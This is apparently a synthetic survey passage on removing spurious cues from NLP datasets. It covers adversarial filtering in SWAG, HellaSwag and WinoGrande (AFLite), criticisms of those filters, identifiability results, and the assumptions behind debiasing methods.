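If 20,000 examples are reweighted so that those the cue gets right and those it gets wrong have equal total weight, the effective sample size is 7,200 when the cue is right 90% of the time and 792 when it is right 99% of the time. Learning from Failure still improved accuracy on coloured digits by 28 points when only one image in 200 showed a digit without its usual colour, but recognising digits takes far less data than judging how two sentences relate.

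This shortage limited confidence regularisation on QQP. The word-overlap model in *Mind the Trade-off* gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP's training examples, compared with 12% of MNLI's. Most of the softened targets were therefore close to uniform and gave the main model little training signal. Accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, and accuracy on QQP duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. With 2,500 PAWS examples added to the training data, confidence regularisation scored 77.1% on the remaining PAWS examples, compared with 71.6% for standard training on the same data.

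## Filtering predictable examples out of the dataset

*Adversarial filtering* deletes or replaces the examples whose labels a helper model predicts too easily, whereas reweighting keeps every example and changes how much each one counts. The dataset's builders don't need to specify which cues make the labels predictable, and they can filter test sets as well as training sets.

### Replacing wrong answers in SWAG and HellaSwag

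*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique for a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano". In the correct ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In one of the three wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The correct endings come from real captions. People writing wrong endings would probably have left artifacts like those in SNLI, so a language model generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question.

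The filter was designed to remove stylistic signs that an ending was generated. Each question started with nine endings from its pool of generated ones. In every round, a program split the questions at random and trained classifiers on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, it replaced up to two easily recognised endings per question with endings from the pool that the classifiers rated as more likely to be real. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and the probability a language model assigned to the ending. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then checked the endings. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time stayed below 60%.

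BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that it scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also in random order, compared with 25% for guessing. The filter had removed the stylistic cues that simple classifiers could detect, but it had left others that BERT could detect.

Running the filter again with BERT-Large as the classifier did not fix this. BERT-Large's accuracy stayed at about 75% no matter how many endings the program replaced, because the whole pool differed too much from human writing. With endings from GPT, a stronger generator, accuracy fell below 30%. Replacement therefore works only if the pool contains convincing wrong answers. HellaSwag uses GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and adds longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on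 it, and people scored 95.6%.

After filtering, people at first chose the real ending for only 60% of the video captions, because some of the generated endings that fooled BERT were also plausible to people. Workers flagged these endings over several rounds, and replacing them raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%.

### How AFLite deletes examples

A dataset like SNLI has no pool of spare wrong answers. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced AFLite, which deletes examples instead of replacing parts of them. The WinoGrande dataset is modelled on problems such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", where the task is to decide what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, and 53,000 passed a check by other workers.

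AFLite then works as follows, with the settings for WinoGrande in brackets:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside (RoBERTa, 6,000 questions). Use the model to turn each remaining example into a vector, its *embedding*.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part of fixed size (10,000) and a held-out part.
3. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings in the training part, and record its predictions for the held-out part.
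4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ classifiers (64).
5. Score each example by the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
6. Delete the $k$ highest-scoring examples (500), but only those with a score of at least $\tau$ (0.75).
7. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than $k$ examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

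Suppose an example is in the held-out part for 20 of the 64 splits, and the classifiers predict its label correctly 18 times. Its score is 18/20 = 0.9, which is above 0.75, so AFLite deletes it, though probably in a later round if 500 other examples score higher. An example with 14 correct predictions out of 20 scores 0.7 and stays.

The scores become less precise as the dataset shrinks. With 47,000 questions left, each one gets about 50 held-out predictions per round. With 12,000 left, most questions are in the training part of each split, so each one gets only about 11.

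Deleting in small batches prevents AFLite from reversing a cue. Suppose a task has two labels and 1,000 examples contain a cue word, 900 of them with the label it predicts. If the classifiers can use only that word, they always predict that label, so the 900 score 1 and the 100 counterexamples score 0. Deleting all 900 at once would leave a dataset in which the word always appears with the other label. If AFLite deletes 100 per round, 100 examples remain under each label after eight rounds. The word then no longer predicts the label, the scores drop to about 0.5, and the deletions stop.

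This discards 800 correctly labelled examples. If a cue predicts the correct label on a fraction $q$ of $n$ examples, balancing by deletion leaves $2n(1-q)$ examples. With 20,000 examples, deletion leaves 4,000 at $q=0.9$ and 400 at $q=0.99$, while reweighting gives effective sample sizes of 7,200 and 792. Deletion may still be preferable for large networks, which can memorise a few heavily weighted examples.

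AFLite kept 12,282 WinoGrande questions. Many of the questions it deleted shared a pattern of sentiment. In one, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so matching their sentiment gives the right answer, the balls. No single word predicts the answer, so a filter based on word counts would have difficulty finding the pattern.

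Sakaguchi and colleagues also measured how differently the two answer options were distributed along the main direction of variation in the embeddings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions fell from 2.53 to 0.12 with AFLite, but only to 2.42 with a filter based on word counts and 2.51 with random deletion. AFLite used the same embeddings to choose what to delete, so this measure should drop sharply. The best model answered 79.1% of the filtered questions correctly, and people answered 94% correctly.

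### The objective that AFLite approximates

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, state the problem that AFLite tries to solve. For a subset $S$ of the dataset $D$, let $s_i$ be the probability that a classifier trained on a random part of $S$ without example $i$ predicts its label correctly. The average of these scores is the *representation bias* of $S$, and the aim is to find the subset of at least $n$ examples that minimises it:

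$$\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \ge n} R(S), \qquad R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} s_i.$$

AFLite has far too many subsets to check them all, so it removes the examples with the highest scores, which lowers the average most in the short run. The result is approximate because each deletion changes the classifiers and therefore the scores of the remaining examples.

AFLite's objective doesn't distinguish cues from legitimate information. The embeddings come from a model fine-tuned on the task, so a linear classifier can often recover the model's answer from them. AFLite then deletes the example, whether the model relied on a cue or solved it properly.

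### Results on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa-large embeddings to reduce SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 182,000. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the filtered set, a random subset of the same size, and the full set. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed items of HANS, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Examples | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
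|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random subset | 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| AFLite | 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The filtered set gives the highest accuracy in all three categories, although the constituent score has a standard deviation of 15 points. Product of experts raised accuracy on non-entailed items partly by making BERT predict non-entailment more often. Filtering could have the same effect, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real without scores for the entailed items.

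On seven other diagnostic tests, of skills such as logic and robustness to typing errors, filtering made little difference, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.1 compared with full SNLI. On questions that need world knowledge, training on the random subset gave the best result, 56.4%, compared with 53.9% for the filtered set and 51.8% for the full set. Filtering helped more on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples written to fool a model. After further training on that dataset's own examples, filtering raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% on its first round, but by less than three points on each of the other two.

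In a separate experiment, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training set more strictly, leaving 92,000 examples, and filtered the evaluation set too. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set accounts for little of the drop, because RoBERTa trained on 92,000 random examples still scored 88.3% on ordinary SNLI. When the filtering used a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, so the repeated rounds do lower accuracy further.

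Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above a third. Some of the excess may come from uneven labels, since the filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions.

Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The examples that Le Bras and colleagues print suggest why. AFLite deleted a contradiction about a woman preparing to sleep on a treadmill, which fits a known pattern in SNLI. But it also deleted the pair "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles", which is just easy. It kept "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", which is labeled neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples.

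Choosing examples well does not always make up for having fewer of them. A network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 10.4% on a set of unusually hard photographs. A network trained on a random 40% scored 8.5%, and one trained on the full collection scored 20.6%.

### Penalising the model used as the filter

The choice of filter can affect how models rank on a filtered test set. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used AFLite to filter the validation sets of MNLI, SNLI and two commonsense datasets, taking the embeddings from each of 18 pretrained models in turn. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

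Stronger filters made the data harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on unfiltered MNLI, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. A model typically dropped several places, and never rose, when the filter used embeddings from its own pretrained version.

Some of the changes in ranking may be noise. After strong filtering, models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few answers could change a model's rank. But noise alone would not explain why models so consistently ranked lower on sets filtered with their own embeddings.

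HellaSwag offers some contrary evidence, since BERT-Large was used as the filter and still scored higher than every other model tested. Le Bras and colleagues also found that filtering SNLI with a much weaker model lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 78.9%, so filtering can make a dataset harder for models other than the one used as the filter. Neither result rules out an unfair ranking, however, because BERT-Large might have led by more under another filter.

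Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which would spread the disadvantage among them but require much more computation. They also advise against using the filter model's own score to judge how hard the new test is.

### Ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Phang and colleagues found another problem, which using several filters would not solve. Five people had labelled each validation example in MNLI and SNLI, and they agreed less on the examples that AFLite kept than on the rest. Agreement on the kept examples fell further with stronger filters. Agreement was consistently high on the examples deleted in the first round.

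Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. AFLite would tend to keep all three kinds. A good classifier predicts the correct label for a mislabelled example, and AFLite counts this as a failed prediction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test examples are mislabelled and the filter keeps 167, the same share as in the strict version of SNLI. If it keeps all 50, the mislabelled share rises from 5% to 30%.

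Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial data collection doesn't meaningfully address why benchmarks fail. They call for better design, more reliable labels, larger test sets and more attention to social bias. Keeping only the examples that models get wrong can work against two of these goals, because it raises the share of doubtful labels and shrinks the test set.

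Examples with low agreement can still be useful, because people sometimes disagree for good reasons. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and testing whether models can predict how people's answers are split. Ordinary accuracy counts only the majority label as correct, even when the vote was close.

### How far balancing can go

Better models can find cues that earlier filters missed, which leads dataset builders to filter more aggressively. Schwartz and Stanovsky call this an arms race. Scores rose within a few years, from 59% for the first models to 86% for the best on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

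They argue that this can't produce a dataset that is free of spurious correlations and that a model can still learn from. In their two-word reviews, balancing word pairs left nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn in any language dataset.

Another of their examples, the XOR function, helps explain what happens when AFLite uses a stronger model. The function's output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

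| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear classifier can't learn XOR from the two inputs, so AFLite wouldn't delete XOR examples if it used those inputs directly. But if a network's embedding contains the answer to XOR, a linear classifier can predict it from the embedding, and AFLite deletes examples of a skill that the dataset may have been meant to teach.

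Filtering can also remove the common-sense defaults that Schwartz and Stanovsky consider worth learning. They make an exception for social stereotypes, because the aim there is often to stop a model from learning the default.

They accept that filtering can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes the spurious correlations and leaves enough to learn. AFLite stops well short of the extreme, since its threshold keeps examples that the classifiers predict only moderately well. RoBERTa still scored far above chance on the strict version of SNLI, so the filtered data contained something to learn.

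One of their alternatives is to let a model decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Requiring a model to always choose a label encourages it to rely on words like "great".

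### Amplifying the cues in training

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose testing robustness by amplifying the cues in the training data instead of filtering them out. They remove likely counterexamples from the training set and keep only those in the test set. They argue that subtle cues survive filtering, and that it is difficult to see how a model handles them in filtered data. When the cues are amplified, a model can do well on the test set only by learning something other than the cues.

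They tried three ways of finding counterexamples without naming a cue. The first picks examples on which a model has low confidence in the correct label throughout training, and the second does the same with a model that sees only part of the input. The third clusters examples by their embeddings and picks those whose label is in the minority in their cluster.

The third method had the largest effect. It kept 79% of MNLI's training set, and RoBERTa-large trained on this subset got 50.5% of the test counterexamples right, compared with 71.9% after training on the full set or a random 79% of it. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by only about two points, averaged over the three methods, so the model had still learned the task as usually measured. On the non-entailed items of HANS, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

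A filter based on model errors can select mislabeled examples here too. But Reif and Schwartz compare training sets on the same test examples, so wrong labels can't easily explain a 21-point drop. The difficulty also doesn't seem specific to one family of models. Reif and Schwartz chose the splits with RoBERTa-base, but DeBERTa-large lost about as much accuracy as RoBERTa-large.

Debiasing hardly helped. Reweighting with Utama and colleagues' shallow model raised accuracy on the MNLI counterexamples from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training only on the examples where a model's confidence varied most raised it to 51.4%. The test was severe because both methods need counterexamples to emphasise, and the filtering had removed all those it could find. Putting 20% of them back closed about half of the gap to training on the full dataset. The result therefore applies more to datasets with almost no counterexamples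 than to the original MNLI.

Reif and Schwartz propose the amplified split as an additional test for existing datasets, including ones that models seem to have mastered. They don't recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

### Filters restricted to particular information

AFLite can delete an example because a model solved it properly. One way to avoid this is to hide the information that a proper solution needs. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) does this for tests that use questions about images or videos. Brown, Yang and colleagues train a text-only model on four fifths of the test questions and score it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question has a score. Because the model never sees the images or videos, it can't get a question right through good vision.

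On VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could learn, for example, that over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". The increase was much smaller on MMStar, a benchmark whose builders selected questions that require vision. Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so testing it without the images at that stage did not reveal the difference between the benchmarks.

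Brown and colleagues then compared ways of removing 54% of VSI-Bench. They measured how much a video model, fine-tuned on similar questions, gained from seeing the videos. On the original benchmark, it scored 12.4 points higher with the videos than without them. Random removal left this gap at about 12 points. An automatic filter that repeatedly removed the most predictable questions, as AFLite does, widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7. Handwritten filters for each question type widened it to 16.7, but also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of one type and 2% of another.

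Namjoo and colleagues compared AFLite directly with a filter aimed at named cues. Their method, Audit-Prune, cleans the 790 pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA using the same six surface features as their audit. It fits a logistic classifier to the features and gives each pair $i$ the score

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar\Delta_f > 0].$$

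Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on feature $f$, $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the standardised difference between the pair's true and false answers, and $\bar\Delta_f$ is the average difference across the dataset. A feature counts only if the pair differs on it in the same direction as the dataset average. Suppose true answers usually contain more negation and more words, and negation has a weight of 0.8. If a pair's true answer has 1.5 units more negation than the false one but fewer words, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, because length adds nothing.

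Audit-Prune removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the remaining features barely separate true from false answers. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the separation above a set limit. Refitting matters here too. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The full method reached 0.51 with 401 pairs left.

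AFLite used 64 linear classifiers on embeddings of the answers. The table compares the filters when each leaves 476 pairs. The last column shows how closely the ranking of 14 language models on the remaining pairs matches their ranking on the full benchmark, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Filter | AUC from six surface features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
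| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Random removal | 0.715 | 0.945 |

AFLite removed about half of the measurable leakage, and Audit-Prune removed nearly all of it. But Audit-Prune searched for the same six cues that the test measured, while AFLite had to find them in embeddings that also carry much other information. The comparison shows the advantage of naming the right cues, but not which filter leaves less leakage of other kinds.

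Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether training on the cleaned data improves classifiers. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of nine language models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the 476 pairs left after cleaning, and tested them on 131 new questions whose answers reversed the usual surface cues. Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better with the cleaned data. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full dataset, 45.0% after training on the cleaned data, and 24.2% after training on random sets of 476 pairs. On 131 questions with naturally written answers, none of the nine changed significantly. Namjoo and colleagues did not train classifiers on the pairs that AFLite kept, so it is unclear whether its less targeted filtering would have done as well on either set of questions.

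## What these methods assume in place of bias labels

Training examples without bias labels don't show which features a debiasing method should discourage. Each method therefore assumes some difference between shortcut cues and the intended task, for example that a small model learns the cues first.

### Two features with the same statistics

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each match a binary label on 90% of the training examples and are independent of each other given the label. In photographs of birds, $x_1$ could be the kind of bird and $x_2$ the background. The combinations occur with these frequencies:

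| | $x_2$ matches the label | $x_2$ does not |
|---|---|---|
| **$x_1$ matches the label** | 81% | 9% |
| **$x_1$ does not** | 9% | 1% |

Swapping the names of the two features leaves the table unchanged. A user who wants to classify birds and a user who wants to classify habitats could both have this dataset, so no learner can determine from it which classification is wanted. Counterexamples don't help, because they are equally common for both features. More data doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same table.

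Suppose that in the test data the intended feature still matches the label 90% of the time, but the cue matches it only 10% of the time. A model that follows $x_1$ scores 90% if $x_2$ is the cue and 10% if $x_1$ is, which averages to 50%. Every other rule based on the two features also averages 50% over the two cases.

A real network doesn't treat the two features alike, since backgrounds may be easier for it to recognise than birds. Debiasing methods exploit this difference, but this helps only if the easier feature is the spurious cue.

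### The impossibility result

Unequal accuracy doesn't identify the cue either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which $x_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $x_2$ matches it 85% of the time. The data come in equal parts from two *environments*, meaning sources with different conditions, but nobody recorded which example came from which. Two processes would produce exactly the same pooled data:

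- $x_1$ determines the label with 75% reliability in both environments. The label then determines $x_2$, with 80% reliability in one environment and 90% in the other, so $x_2$ is the cue.
- $x_2$ determines the label with 85% reliability in both environments. The label then determines $x_1$, with 80% reliability in one and 70% in the other, so $x_1$ is the cue.

Lin and colleagues built both versions from coloured digits. In one, the label follows the digit's shape and colour is the cue. The other reverses these roles. The table gives accuracy on test data where the cue matches the label only 10% of the time.

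| Method | Shape intended (%) | Colour intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, environments known | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL uses a standard model to guess the environments. Invariant risk minimisation, which receives the true environments, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. It is the only one of these methods that does well on both versions.

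The general theorem applies when the intended features $X_v$ cause the label through the same mechanism in every environment, while the relation between the label and the other features $X_s$ can vary. The learner sees inputs that combine $X_v$ and $X_s$ without losing information, but doesn't see which environment each input came from. Under the theorem, for any such pooled distribution in which $X_s$ and the label have nonzero joint probability, another process produces the same distribution and has at least part of $X_s$ among its intended features.

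With one intended feature, the proof reverses the order in which the process generates the data:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

The new process draws the cue first, then the label given the cue, and then the originally intended feature given both. The data are the same, but now the cue determines the label.

The theorem doesn't imply that debiasing fails on real datasets. It implies that when debiasing works, some assumption beyond the training distribution was right.

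Lin and colleagues propose recording extra information $Z$ about each example, such as its date or location, and using it to divide the data. They prove that their method identifies the intended features if and only if two conditions hold, given further assumptions such as a sufficiently flexible model. First, no division based on $Z$ may help predict the label once the intended features are known. Second, for every cue, some division based on $Z$ must change how the cue relates to the label. Dividing the examples by their labels, or by inputs and labels together, violates the first condition.

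MNLI's genres would probably fail the second condition for negation, because workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way for every genre. Worker identity might be more useful if workers differed in how they used negation. The amount of information also matters. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the task was to recognise smiling faces, with gender as the cue. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one recorded attribute, the same as with standard training, and 67.3% with seven. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that recovering the intended features is statistically impossible if environments differ too little.

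### Assuming that the model learns the cue first

Weak learners, shallow models and Just Train Twice all depend on a small or briefly trained model relying mainly on the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a simplified network:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the cue agrees with the label. A cue that is right 90% of the time has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature, and one that is right 60% of the time more than five times as strong. Li, Liu and colleagues call the similar requirement behind their centroid method the "strong spurious assumption".

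This assumption fails for the digits labelled by colour, because colour is both the easy feature and the intended one. Learning from Failure scored six points below standard training on these digits, probably because it discouraged the model from using colour.

The assumption can also fail when the cue and the task are about equally hard. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on strings of $+1$s and $-1$s. A function of one set of positions determined the label, and a function of other positions served as the cue. In one version, each function was a parity, the product of the values at its positions. The cue used four positions and the task used ten, so the network learned the cue much earlier, and Just Train Twice could find the counterexamples.

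In another version, the cue and the task were both "staircase" functions, which a network can learn in steps. The network learned parts of each at the same time, so its early errors no longer singled out the counterexamples. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the error set and the true minority group as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The overlap stayed below 0.5, and repeating the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. They also found that the cues in the usual benchmarks are much simpler than the task, which favours methods of this kind.

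Training curves can't verify the assumption, because early accuracy rises the same way whether the model is learning a cue or an easy part of the task. A practitioner can instead read the small model's confident errors, as Sanh and colleagues did for MNLI, and look for a shared surface pattern. Deciding whether that pattern is a cue still requires knowledge of the task.

Even if the small model uses a cue, the main model may not use it on the same examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on examples that both models classified correctly. They removed one token at a time, recorded how much each removal changed the correct label's logit, and automatically scored how similar the changes were for the two models. Two annotators also judged 1,000 of these comparisons, and their judgments closely matched the automatic scores.

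On MNLI, a standard BERT relied on substantially different tokens from the biased model in 32% of these examples, whether the biased model was TinyBERT or a hypothesis-only model. On FEVER, the share was about a third with a claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one example, the biased model predicted contradiction mostly from "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. Reducing the weight of examples where the two models rely on different tokens may waste useful training data. The comparison needs no bias labels, but Amirkhani and Pilehvar note that the main model could be relying on a different cue.

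### Assuming that the training data contain counterexamples

As the experiments with planted digits showed, these methods have little to learn from when the cue is right on nearly every training example.

Sanh and colleagues checked that TinyBERT made some confident errors on MNLI before relying on them. Anyone can repeat this check, preferably on examples held out from the small model's training, because a model can memorise counterexamples it has seen. If the small model makes almost no confident errors, the method has little to learn from. This could mean that the data contain a nearly perfect cue or that the task is easy, and counting the errors can't show which.

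Finding many confident errors doesn't confirm the assumption either, because they may be wrong labels or just hard examples. Reading a random sample of the errors helps when a particular cue is suspected. If none of 200 sampled errors contradicts that cue, the share of all the errors that do is probably below about 1.5%. If nobody suspects the cue, readers have nothing specific to look for.

Automatic grouping isn't yet a reliable substitute for reading the examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, which groups examples by how parts of the input influence a model's prediction. Its labels for minority groups were sometimes only 20% accurate. The study suggests that some minority groups were too small and varied to show a consistent pattern.

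### Assuming that confident errors are counterexamples

A model that follows a cue gets counterexamples wrong, but it also appears wrong when the cue matches the true label and the given label is incorrect. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples with two possible labels, the cue agrees with the true label on 9,500 of them, and 10% of the given labels are wrong, both among those 9,500 and among the 500 counterexamples. A model that always follows the cue then disagrees with the given label on 950 mislabelled examples and 450 correctly labelled counterexamples. Mislabelled examples are 10% of the dataset but 68% of the model's apparent errors. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, mislabelled examples would still be 16% of the apparent errors.

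Ahn and Yun (2022) added wrong labels to image datasets in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*. As the proportion of wrong labels rose, the performance of Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice fell below that of standard training. Cleaning the labels first didn't solve the problem. The cleaning methods removed nearly all the wrong labels, but they also removed many counterexamples, because they too single out examples that are hard to fit.

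Wrong labels harm some debiasing methods more than others. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), several methods tolerated wrong labels on coloured digits, and only Learning from Failure collapsed.

One alternative is to select examples on which the biased model is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its prediction, which doesn't depend on the given label. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, prove for a simple linear model that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the whole dataset, but not among the most uncertain examples. Ahn and Yun combine entropy-based selection with training that tolerates wrong labels. On coloured digits with 1% counterexamples and 10% wrong labels, their method reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for standard training.

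Uncertainty helps only if the biased model is less sure about counterexamples than about other examples. A model that relies only on the word "not" is equally confident whether the correct label is contradiction or entailment. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Oh and colleagues penalise overconfidence when training the model that selects examples.

Wrong labels may also be concentrated in the minority groups. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that this substantially weakened even a method designed to handle wrong labels. Their own method, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble a reference set, remained robust. But the reference set comes from validation data with correct labels and group labels, so the method needs some bias labels.

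Of the four assumptions, this is the easiest to check without bias labels, because people can relabel a random sample of the confident errors. But disagreement with the original label doesn't always mean that label was wrong. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators relabelled 500 MNLI items and explained each label they chose, then judged whether each explanation supported its label. This separated mistakes from reasonable differences in interpretation. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at telling the two apart but did worse than people, though that result is weak evidence about current models.

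Training records can help researchers decide which examples to read first. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded RoBERTa's probability for the given label after each pass through the data. Examples whose probability stayed low were often mislabelled, while those whose probability varied widely were more useful for training. RoBERTa scored 63.5% on a diagnostic set after training on the most variable third of SNLI, compared with 62.0% for the hardest third and 61.8% for the full dataset. But a counterexample that the model never learns also keeps a low probability, so these records can't replace checking the label.

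### Assuming that the cue is not part of the task

A model should ignore cues that have nothing to do with the correct label. Other cues, such as negation, are what Joshi and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient, so a model must use them together with the rest of the input. Neither standard in the dispute over "amazing" therefore works for "not", whether the standard is that a word be uninformative or that changing it leave the label unchanged.

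The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature changes the label. To estimate it, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in about 20 examples, then relabelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. Overlap is necessary in many entailments because changing a shared word usually changes the meaning. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The actor paid the guard".

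The difference affects what debiasing can achieve. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to a quarter of MNLI's examples, mostly neutral ones, then trained RoBERTa on balanced sets of examples either with or without it. Accuracy was about the same on examples with and without "!!". When they repeated the experiment with high and low word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. High-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. Inferring "the entire week" from "the whole week" requires knowing a synonym, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowledge of the world.

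Removing the feature from the model's internal vectors can reduce accuracy. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions from which a linear classifier could recognise overlap. Once most of this information was gone, accuracy on non-entailed high-overlap examples dropped sharply. Removing information about "!!" had no significant effect.

This helps explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing made overlap easier to extract. Joshi and colleagues expected debiasing to make punctuation harder to extract. On their measure, where higher means easier, balancing the data lowered the score for punctuation from 47.6 to 10.2, but product of experts lowered it only to 42.9 and debiased focal loss left it at 48.5.

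A practitioner can repeat the replacement test without bias labels, but only for a feature that someone has already named. No one can check this assumption for an unnamed feature, and the method may train the model to rely less on legitimate information.

Even with a named feature, the replacement test shows only whether the feature matters to the label. To test whether a model treats a necessary feature as sufficient, researchers need examples that keep the feature but change the context and the label, and the result depends on how they make that change. Joshi and colleagues' BERT scored 12.9% on non-entailed, high-overlap examples from HANS and 82.5% on such examples from MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of BERT's errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

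## How far the measured gains hold up

A higher score on a challenge set does not always mean that a model relies less on shortcuts. Researchers may have tuned the method on the challenge set itself, or the gain may come from a few lucky training runs. The method may also exploit patterns in how the challenge set was built, or the model may have switched to a shortcut that the set doesn't cover.

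### Choosing settings without group labels

Ordinary validation data are poorly suited to choosing a debiasing method's settings, because the cues predict the label there too. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark and colleagues followed earlier work and chose the entropy penalty for learned-mixin on the test sets. They suggest it would be better to tune on development data with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets included such data. On Adversarial SQuAD, the entire nine-point gain depends on the penalty. The chosen penalty strengths also differed by a factor of 400 between datasets, so a value tuned on one may not suit another.

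Utama and colleagues didn't use the test sets for tuning. They later checked their shallow models against two known cues, which they concede in a footnote may seem to go against the spirit of using no prior knowledge. The check didn't influence the settings, so it doesn't undermine their results, but nobody could run it on a new dataset where no cue has been identified.

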